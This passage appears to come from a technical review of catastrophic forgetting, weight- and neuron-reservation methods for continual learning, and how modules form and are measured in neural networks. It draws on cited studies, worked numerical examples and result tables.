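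The fitted equation is less certain than these broad patterns. It could include any of 286 polynomial terms, up to the tenth degree in three variables, and its coefficients varied between runs, though Wasilewski and colleagues report that the main relationships kept their signs. They also acknowledge that they did not link retention directly to accuracy. A feature that rotated by 90 degrees without shrinking would count as fully retained, and Masip and colleagues' results show that performance can worsen even when a feature grows.

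### Which layers change

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that forgetting mainly changes the later layers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. CKA showed little change in the layers near the input and much more near the output. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected accuracy on that task, so learning it did not require changing those layers.

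After a network had learned a second task, resetting its highest layers to their weights from before that task considerably raised its accuracy on the first. Resetting the same number of the lowest layers helped much less, which suggests that changes in the higher layers cause most of the forgetting. EWC and replay reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the higher layers stable.

To study similarity between tasks, Ramasesh and colleagues used a simplified network whose features stay fixed while its final weights keep training. A gradient step on a new image $x'$ changes the score of an old image $x$ by

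$$-\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},$$

where $g$ lists an image's features and the last factor is the derivative of the new image's error with respect to its score. Suppose the old image has features (1, 0), final weights (1, 0), and therefore a score of 1. A new image with features (0, 1) can't change that score. A second copy of the old image with the same label won't change it either, because its error is zero. But a new image with features (0.6, 0.8) and a target of −1 starts with a score of 0.6, and correcting it with squared error cuts the old score to 0.04.

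Forgetting should then be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed this by blending the old task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in different proportions to vary the similarity. How similar two tasks are also depends on what the network has learned. Training a network only to distinguish two animals does not push it to represent vehicles very differently from animals. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task encouraged this separation and could reduce later forgetting.

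Masip and colleagues' toy network loosely fits this pattern. Tasks that shared no features, or used shared features in the same way, were forgotten less than those in between, but the gap between features with no role (36%) and those with an opposite role (33%) is small.

Their case study of a real network gave a different result for the early layers, where features gained capacity. They trained a six-layer vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with a separate output for each pair, and used a crosscoder to estimate 192 features in each layer they examined. In the last layer, the features most important to each old task became weaker but did not overlap much more. To test whether accuracy fell because the old classifiers misread the features, they built new classifiers from the features' current directions and original importance. This restored accuracy only on the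 first task, which suggests that fading caused most of the loss on the other tasks. When a single output covered all the classes, overlap mattered more and fading less.

The fading could be partly an artefact of the crosscoder, which gives each feature a single activation per image, shared by all versions of the network. If a later version detects the same concept on somewhat different images, the shared activation predicts that version's response less well, and the fitted arrow shrinks. The crosscoder's training also penalizes long arrows. A newly trained linear probe would test more directly whether the old classes were still readable.

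In language models, it is unclear which layers change most during forgetting. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports the greatest change in the middle layers of ten open-weight models trained successively on coding, mathematics and medical questions. Coding accuracy fell by 34 to 47 percentage points, and CKA similarity in those layers was between 0.41 and 0.61. But the paper also reports the same training for ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5, without explaining how an outside researcher fine-tuned them. It also lists the same coding accuracy for Llama 4 Scout (35.1%) after the second task in one table and after the third in another. These results need independent confirmation before they can count as evidence that the middle layers change most.

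Whole layers may also be too coarse a unit for studying forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* proposes a measure of how much particular circuits degrade, and uses it to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

### Capabilities that training hides

A language model can stop using a capability that its weights still support. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, that made a capability seem to have changed. Further training on a task that needed the capability revived it within a few gradient steps.

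Fast relearning suggests that a capability survived, but the new training might have taught it again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment that rules this out. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

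To check whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Test accuracy was nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of the new task, and still 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them. It had lost what the researchers call task alignment, the ability to use those facts to answer questions.

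They also cite a safety experiment in which training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as totally obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge because refusing is one general behaviour, which ten examples might teach from scratch. Repeating the refusal training on a model without safety training would help settle whether they can.

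Zheng and colleagues traced the loss of alignment largely to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that the top layers drove forgetting. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and Zheng and colleagues' model had to keep answering questions in the same form while learning new facts, so neither result justifies a general rule about where forgetting happens.

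### A shift that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which old facts came back without retraining on old data. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. Each set drew its answers from its own lists, such as a separate list of cities. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came only from B's lists. Recall of A collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

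A small model of memory explains the collapse. Each fact has a key, which represents its subject:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

All keys share the direction $\mu$, while $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Any two keys therefore have an inner product of about $\alpha$, so each training step on the new facts moves every old fact's activations by about $\alpha$ times the average correction. At first, all the new facts need the same correction, towards B's list.

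For example, suppose the right answer to an old question about A scores 5, another answer from A's list scores 3, and the best answer from B's list scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every score on B's list, B's best answer rises to 6 and the model wrongly chooses it. The right answer still scores higher than the other answer from A's list, so subtracting 4 from every score on B's list would make the model choose correctly again.

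The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the activations to a fixed length. If the part specific to a fact has length 1 and the shared shift has length 3 at right angles to it, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.32. This shrinking helps at first, because the new facts' specific parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts give the right answers and shrinking them hurts. Training therefore reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the small model, recall of A never recovered.

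In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from an accumulation of changes specific to each fact. So the same training run first hid old facts and later erased some of them.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on real facts it could already recall. After the model was trained on invented people with randomly assigned answers, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. After it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, its recall never recovered. The researchers suggest that the shared shift remained useful in the second case because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, though the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

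Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update brought back most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence for hidden knowledge than fast relearning, because the edit uses no old facts, so the model could not have relearned them from it. The edit also made the model recall fewer new facts. But once the model had learned some new facts, the edited model remembered more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones.

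Masip and colleagues' simpler feature model only partly explains this kind of forgetting. In the model, the shift is a change to one feature that every fact shares, while the features specific to each fact stay nearly in place. Average capacity across the specific features might therefore hardly change while recall collapses. The model also has no normalization, so it can't reproduce the recovery. It describes how features fade, turn and crowd together, which gives researchers specific changes to look for in a language model, but it doesn't predict which will dominate.

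## Protecting old tasks by reserving weights and neurons

Many continual-learning methods prevent forgetting by reserving some weights or neurons for each task. Räuker and colleagues argue that this also makes a network easier to interpret, because researchers can describe a part by the task it serves, and a neuron reserved for one task is less likely to detect features from several unrelated ones. Casper makes the same argument and treats such methods as interpretability tools. The argument holds only if the methods separate the tasks and if knowing a part's task helps explain what the part computes.

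### Freezing the weights that survive pruning

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) uses pruning to make room for new tasks. After training on the first task, the method deletes the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer, briefly retrains the rest to recover accuracy, and freezes them. Training on the second task updates only the deleted weights, but the network uses the frozen ones too. The method repeats these steps for each new task and stores a mask that records which weights each task uses. At test time, the user has to specify the task so that the network can switch off the weights it learned later.

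In the earlier example of forgetting, a neuron computed $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and task A (output 1 on the input (1, 1)) gave it weights of (0.5, 0.5). Task B was to output 0 on (1, 0). If pruning deletes $w_1$, retraining raises $w_2$ to 1, and weights of (0, 1) solve both tasks. If pruning deletes $w_2$, retraining raises $w_1$ to 1. Freezing $w_1$ there protects task A, but the network can't learn task B because the free weight, $w_2$, has no effect on the input (1, 0).

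Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, a large image network trained on ImageNet, then trained it to recognize birds, cars and flowers too. Pruning 75% of the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%, and it stayed there however many tasks they added. Errors on the new tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with a separate network for each task. They compared their method with Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep giving its old answers on the new images. With that method, the ImageNet error rose to 39.2%. They didn't test EWC.

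Each task leaves fewer free weights for the next. In a version that pruned 50% of the weights after ImageNet and 75% of the newly trained weights after each later task, ImageNet kept 67 million of the 134 million weights, the first added task about 17 million and the second about 13 million. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task added and 19.9% when they were the third.

Whole neurons would be easier to label than scattered weights, but they were much harder to free up. When Mallya and Lazebnik pruned entire filters (the neurons of an image network), they could remove only about 30%, nearly all from the last few layers, without substantially reducing ImageNet accuracy. The error on birds was then 35.7%, compared with 24.2% when they pruned single weights and 36.8% when they trained only a new output layer.

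### Learning a mask over neurons

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, reserved neurons by learning which ones to use while learning the task itself. Their method, HAT, multiplies each neuron's output by a mask value between 0 and 1, and training pushes these values towards the two extremes. After each task, HAT records the highest mask value that any task so far has given each neuron. When a later task trains the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, HAT changes its gradient $g_{ij}$ to

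$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\big]\,g_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the recorded values. If earlier tasks used both neurons, the weight is frozen. If they used only one, the weight can change freely without harming them, because their masks switch the other neuron off.

A penalty on mask values leaves capacity for later tasks. It applies only to neurons not already reserved for earlier tasks, so a new task can reuse old neurons without adding to the penalty.

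Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order. They measured each old task's accuracy on a scale where 0 matches a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 matches guessing. After eight tasks, the average score was −0.06 for HAT, −0.25 for EWC and −0.66 for ordinary training. If guessing were 10% accurate and joint training 90%, these scores would mean accuracies of about 85%, 70% and 37%. The score also falls when a network fails to learn a task, so two other methods that never forget, because they freeze everything they have learned, still scored −0.11 and −0.17.

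HAT eventually runs out of neurons too. According to *AdaHAT* (2026), methods like HAT work well while there is spare capacity but deteriorate drastically on long sequences of tasks once it is gone. AdaHAT, a later version of HAT, therefore allows small changes to reserved weights, which improves performance but makes the task labels less exact.

### Letting only a few neurons respond

PackNet and HAT both require the boundaries between tasks to be specified. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with a network based on a model of biological memory. The network has one hidden layer. Each input and each neuron's incoming weight vector have length 1, so a neuron's initial activation is the cosine similarity between them. The neurons then compete, and only the $k$ most active stay on, typically 10 out of 1,000 or 10,000.

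If four neurons have activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and $k$ is 2, the network subtracts the third-highest value from all four and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. Each input trains at most $k$ neurons, so a class that looks unlike earlier ones mostly trains neurons that those classes don't use. Without the fixed length, a few neurons with large weights would be among the top $k$ on almost every input, and each new task would overwrite them. In one comparison, removing the fixed length cut final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 20%.

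Bricken and colleagues trained networks on two classes at a time, then tested them on all ten without indicating which pair an image came from. The table gives final accuracy with 10,000 neurons.

| Dataset | Sparse memory | EWC | Both combined | All classes trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 65% | 86% | 93% |
| MNIST | 53% | 67% | 86% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52% | 72% | 72% | 90% |

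With 1,000 neurons and only one active at a time, sparse memory beat EWC on MNIST (69% to 61%) and Fashion-MNIST (73% to 68%). The CIFAR-10 test was less like learning from scratch, because the networks had first trained on ImageNet and their inputs came from another pretrained network.

The EWC scores depend heavily on tuning. An earlier comparison reported 19.8% for EWC on MNIST, but Bricken and colleagues reached 63.2% in a similar test. The network had become so confident on each task that EWC gave almost every weight a low importance score, as in the one-weight example above. They fixed this by making the network's answers less confident while EWC scored the weights.

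Sparse memory reserves no fixed share of the network for a task, but it has other drawbacks. A small $k$ reduces forgetting but lowers accuracy when the network can learn all the classes at once. The method also needs fixed input representations. When Bricken and colleagues trained the earlier layers at the same time, many neurons stopped responding to any input and the network failed to learn continually.

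### What a task label leaves out

In PackNet, a weight's task label shows when the network learned it, but not everything it is used for. Every later task uses all the weights frozen before it, so a weight labelled "birds" may also help to recognize cars. The weights added for a task may also contribute only a small part of that task's computation. When Mallya and Lazebnik kept only 5% of VGG-16's weights for a new task, pruning raised the error on that task by at most about two percentage points. Studying the "bird" weights alone would therefore miss most of the computation that recognizes birds.

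A reserved neuron can also compute different functions for different tasks. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ for task A, and task B adds a connection that makes it compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$. PackNet and HAT both allow this, because task A's mask removes the new connection's effect. A description of the neuron that is correct under one task's mask can therefore be wrong under another's.

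Even a neuron that serves a single task can be polysemantic. If it responds to both beaks and wings, the label "birds" is correct but doesn't separate the two. Reserving fewer neurons for each task could make polysemanticity worse. If a task has five features but only two neurons, the features have to overlap, arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, whereas five neurons would allow each feature an orthogonal direction. Keeping tasks apart may therefore reduce interference between them but increase it within each one.

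Of these three methods, only sparse memory has a direct measurement of how interpretable its neurons are. For each neuron, Bricken and colleagues calculated the share of activations that came from each CIFAR-10 class, then the entropy of those shares. They averaged the entropies across neurons, giving more active neurons more weight. The third column converts each average into an equivalent number of equally common classes, using the earlier formula for effective features and assuming the entropies use natural logarithms.

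| Network | Average entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | 0.99 | 2.7 | 54% |
| Same, without subtracting the next-highest activation | 1.36 | 3.9 | 35% |
| Ordinary network with only the top $k$ neurons on | 1.48 | 4.4 | 29% |
| Sparse memory without fixed-length weights | 1.96 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 2.25 | 9.5 | 21% |

Forgetting was generally lower when neurons were more selective, which supports the claim that different parts of the network come to handle different kinds of input. But responding to few classes is different from detecting one understandable feature. A neuron that detects blue backgrounds might respond to aeroplanes, ships and birds and have an entropy of 1.1, although its function is simple. One that responds only to frogs has an entropy of 0, even if it detects both green skin and wet leaves. The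 entropy measure also counts weak and strong responses equally, which could make ReLU neurons look less selective than they are.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a version directly on CIFAR-10 pixels and displayed the weights of randomly chosen neurons as pictures. Several looked like a bird, a frog, a deer or a horse, and the three images that most activated the frog neuron were frogs. The weights are better evidence of what a neuron computes than a task label is, because they are the template that the neuron compares with the image. In a deep network, later neurons receive other neurons' outputs instead of pixels, so their weights don't form a picture.

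### Updating a few memory slots in a language model

Recent work on language models chooses what to update for each batch of text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one block of ordinary neurons in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only the few slots whose keys best match it. When the model learns a new fact, the method updates only slots that this text uses often and that ordinary text rarely uses. It scores slot $i$ as

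$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is how many of those read the slot. Search engines use a similar score to find the words that distinguish a document.

Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the current reads but appears in 999 of 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is about 0.00005. A slot with 1% of the reads that appears in only nine of those batches scores 0.046, about 900 times as much. The first slot probably does something general, such as handling grammar, so changing it would affect many other texts.

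Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The models' scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which updated at most 500 slots at each step, lowered scores by 11% for the same amount of new learning.

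The reported runs used plain gradient descent for the memory and AdamW for the other two methods. This difference doesn't seem to explain the result, because sparse updating still forgot less when every method used AdamW, and the other two methods learned fewer of the new facts with plain gradient descent. Fine-tuning the whole memory model caused severe forgetting, so adding the memory layer wasn't enough on its own.

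*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models pretrained without them and reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

The slots give some idea of where a fact is stored. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model reads both for every rewording of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, but updating 25 slots per step was enough for the model to learn the answer. The slots chosen for updating were often the ones the model read around names. Linking slots to a single fact is more specific than linking them to "task A", but it still doesn't show what each slot contributes. Restoring the updated slots to their old values and checking whether only that fact disappears would at least test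 whether the fact is stored there.

### Protecting features and circuits

A method can also protect what the weights compute while letting the weights change. If a feature's value is $uvx$ and training changes $(u, v)$ from (2, 3) to (3, 2), both weights change but the value stays at $6x$. A penalty on weight changes can discourage this harmless update, while a penalty on changes to the feature's value does not. *From Weights to Features* (2026) takes the second approach, using an SAE to guide a penalty on activations.

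*SAE-FD* (2026) applies distillation to SAE features. It includes their values from before the final ReLU, because a feature that the ReLU has set to zero gets no gradient that could restore it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also tries to reduce forgetting with SAEs.

These methods can protect only what the SAE captures. Even if they reduce forgetting, the SAE may not have found the right features, because holding any large set of activations steady might have the same effect. A useful control would be to repeat the training with an equally strong penalty on random directions.

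A method can protect old tasks without explaining what the protected weights do. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) freezes the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, whatever they represent, and reports that this nearly eliminates forgetting in large models. *TRACE* (2026) searches for each task's core parameters and activates them selectively.

So far, researchers have used circuits more to measure damage to old tasks than to choose updates. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and kept more of its original circuits than one trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the reinforcement learning model also learned the new task more slowly, so part of the difference may come from how much each model had learned.

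### Keeping the explanations themselves

A network can keep giving the right answers to an old task while the way it computes them changes. Suppose a network's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixels, and it should output 1 on (1, 1). If later training changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the answer is still right, but the saliency map moves from the first pixel to the second. Ordinary replay would not reverse this change, because the error on the stored example is zero.

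Ebrahimi and colleagues proposed in 2021 to store saliency maps along with the replayed images and penalize changes to the maps. In the two-pixel example, the total change in the map is 2, so the penalty would push the weights back even though the answer hasn't changed. They hoped that a network that keeps relying on the same pixels in the replayed images would also stay accurate on new images of the old classes.

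ICICLE, a 2023 method, does something similar for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes, such as a particular bird's beak. Training on new classes can shift the network's features until the "beak" prototype matches wings instead. ICICLE penalizes changes in how old prototypes match images, so that their original descriptions remain usable.

Both methods train the network to preserve its explanations, so they link continual learning to interpretability more closely than reserving weights does. But they can only preserve the explanations the network started with. If it originally recognized cows by the grass around them, replaying its saliency maps would train it to keep relying on the grass.

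## Modules in neural networks: finding them and training for them

Researchers who reserve weights for each task choose how to divide the network. Divisions might also emerge during training, either on their own or because the training method encourages them. If the resulting parts had separate functions, researchers could explain them one at a time.

Structural modules have dense connections inside and few outside, while functional modules do separable jobs. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a modular system by its connections and adds that modules are typically specialized and largely autonomous. In neural networks, either kind of modularity can appear without the other.

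Take the earlier example of a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second. It consists of two unconnected structural modules, each with its own job. Now suppose the network represents the same two features at 45 degrees to the neurons, both before and after the layer. The weight matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-0.5\\-0.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer still does two independent jobs, but each input neuron now affects both output neurons. Grouping neurons by their connections can no longer fully separate the jobs, though a method that used feature directions could.

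### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules using only a network's weights. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. For a division into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$, they calculated the normalized cut, or n-cut:

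$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)} .$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' connection strengths, which counts each connection inside the cluster twice, once for the neuron at each end.

Suppose two groups each have a total internal weight of 9, and a weight of 1 joins them. Each volume is 9 + 9 + 1, or 19, so the n-cut is 1/19 + 1/19, or about 0.11. If the same total weight were split into 5 inside each group and 9 between them, the n-cut would be 9/19 + 9/19, or about 0.95. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary, which is 5% in the first case and 47% in the second.

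Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large network, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each neuron a set of coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. Filan and colleagues usually set the number of clusters to 12.

Methods designed for other kinds of network can give misleading results when used to find modules in neural networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) examines the Louvain algorithm, which compares the strength of each connection with the strength expected in a random network where any two nodes may connect. In a simple layered network, only neurons in consecutive layers connect, so the algorithm tends to split genuine modules into smaller pieces.

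### Trained networks and shuffled ones

Any network with a few large weights and many small ones may divide fairly well into modules by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they shuffled the weights within each layer. The table shows results for small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and the L1 penalty raises the training loss in proportion to the total absolute size of the weights. Pruning here removed 90% of the weights.

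| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, then pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning made most of these networks more clusterable, and dropout widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks. But the differences are small in absolute terms. With 12 clusters, an n-cut of 8.35 means about 70% of the connection strength crosses a cluster boundary, compared with 77% after shuffling. A researcher who studied one of these clusters alone would ignore most of its connections.

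The L1 result shows that sparsity and clusterability are different properties. Shuffling the weights in those networks made them far easier to divide, so training had arranged the remaining weights in a way that connected the parts of each network more strongly than a random arrangement would.

Convolutional image networks gave weaker results. None of the small pruned ones had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 usually had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles only after both dropout and pruning. Six published ImageNet networks each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but for ResNet-50 the difference was only 1.4% (4.125 against an average of 4.185).

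Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form because a task has separate parts. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one task the digits always matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which favors reading the two halves separately. After pruning, the network's n-cut was 8% below the shuffled average on the addition task, compared with 1% for matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%, so the difference between the tasks nearly disappeared.

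Another of their experiments shows that clusters can form without any meaningful division of labour, when networks learn a task that has no parts a person could describe. They trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and became no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label and became about as clusterable as those trained on real digits.

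### Removing clusters to see what they do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They clustered the neurons in image classifiers by their weights or by correlations between their activations, then split each cluster by layer. They removed each resulting group and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer.

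In most networks, more groups were unusually important than chance would predict, but the average group often was not. To measure the average, the researchers used

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu},$$

where $x$ is the damage from removing a group and $\mu$ the average damage from removing random ones. A value of 1 means no difference. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the average was 1.21 in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet but 0.68 in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. If every group in a network had the same value, these would correspond to about 1.5 times and half the damage from a random group.

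The clusters did not generally specialize in classes. If a cluster specialized in dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on other classes. But removing a cluster usually produced a smaller difference between the most and least affected classes than removing a random group did.

Neurons in the same cluster often responded to related patterns. Hod and colleagues generated images to activate a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible, and usually achieved stronger activation for clusters than for random groups. For clusters based on activations, this result is partly circular, because the method had already grouped neurons that tend to be active together. On CIFAR-10, those clusters scored 1.33 and 1.38 on the same scale, while clusters based on weights scored 0.87 and 1.01. But in the ImageNet networks, weight-based clusters scored 1.04 to 1.10, which the circularity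 cannot explain.

Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, because it does not identify what any group does. Their findings fit the report mentioned earlier that pruning made a vision transformer's weights, but not its computation, more modular.

How much a group of components appears to matter also depends on how the damage from removing it is measured. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped attention heads that were active together, removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of heads. In the language model Pythia 1B, the extra damage from removing one group was 1.95 standard deviations when measured by the prediction error, but 52.5 when measured by the score of the correct next token. In OLMo 1B, the prediction error gave 36 standard deviations, but the paper describes this figure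 as inflated because the damage varied so little across the random sets, which can make even a small effect equal many standard deviations.

### Whether a network reuses its modules

Clusters of neurons can also miss functional modules when two jobs share neurons but use different weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compared neurons to wires that carry information, with the weights doing the computation, so they looked for functional modules among individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one chosen job, much like the masks used for circuit discovery.

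They expected a modular network to use different weights for different operations and the same weights whenever it repeats an operation. Networks largely met the first condition. When a network learned both addition and multiplication with the same input and output neurons, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between.

The second condition failed in an experiment by Csordás and colleagues, who trained networks to calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two additions had separate input and output neurons. One network was feedforward and the other was an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and could in principle use the same adder twice. The table shows accuracy after masking, where guessing would give 1%.

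| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything outside that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The last row is a control, because a mask can sometimes assemble a solution that the network does not use. Removing the masked weights destroyed one addition and left the other almost intact, which should not happen if the network did not use those weights. Each network had therefore learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights.

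An ordinary feedforward network has to do both additions at once, so it needs two adders. To make it possible to share one adder, the researchers gave an LSTM one pair of numbers at a time, but it still kept separate adders.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because it requires routing. A shared adder would need to receive numbers from different places in the same format and send its answers to different destinations. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and training doesn't specifically encourage the network to separate the two functions.

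They found the same lack of sharing in continual learning when they trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of MNIST digits were rearranged. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each rearrangement and reused the later layers. Instead, it mostly used free weights for each new task and shared old ones only when free weights ran out. Methods that reserve weights for each task may therefore store several copies of the same computation for different tasks.

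This makes interpretation more work, because explaining one adder does not explain the other. It can also hide the fact that a network only seems to follow a rule. The team tested networks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The networks had learned every kind of command, but in the LSTM, a mask trained only on examples that did not combine "jump" with other words removed almost half the output weights for that action. The LSTM apparently relied on extra weights for those combinations instead of applying one general rule for "twice".

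In image classifiers, the masks identified weights that mattered mainly to one class. Removing the weights for aeroplanes led the network to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found no class-specific clusters of neurons, but both results can hold because a neuron that serves many classes can have some connections that matter to only one.

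### Charging for long connections

Training can also encourage modules to form. Salatiello describes earlier simulations in which a cost on connections led networks to evolve modular structures. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted this idea to gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), places every neuron at a point in space and minimizes

$$L + \lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}| ,$$

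where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the charge. The full method also charges for biases. If every distance were equal, the sum would be an ordinary L1 penalty. With the settings Liu and colleagues used for simple formulas, a connection straight to the next layer has length 0.1 and one that also crosses half the layer's width has length 1.1, so the same weight costs 11 times as much.

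Gradient descent can leave a neuron stuck far from the ones it needs to connect to. Every few hundred steps, the method therefore checks whether swapping two neurons in a layer would shorten the wiring. Each neuron keeps its connections when it is swapped, so the network still computes the same function.

One test used four inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2=(x_1+x_3)^3$. The trained network split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. The structural and functional modules matched here because the two outputs depend on different inputs and share no useful calculation.

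Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula tasks, the error remained small but rose by 28% on one, nearly eightfold on another and elevenfold on the third. Liu and colleagues call the overall drop in performance modest and acknowledge that they tested only small problems.

Modules that look separate may not have separate jobs. When a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, it formed three parallel modules. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This drop fits better with modules that each supply part of the evidence than with majority voting, the comparison Liu and colleagues make. If each module could usually find the answer alone, the other two should still have agreed on it after one was removed. Explaining a module that supplies only part of the evidence does not explain how the network gets an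 answer.

The pattern of modules also depended on tiny differences in the initial weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth noticeably changed the connections in the later layers. The networks kept a similar tree-like shape, so a researcher might be able to generalize about their overall strategy but not about a particular module.

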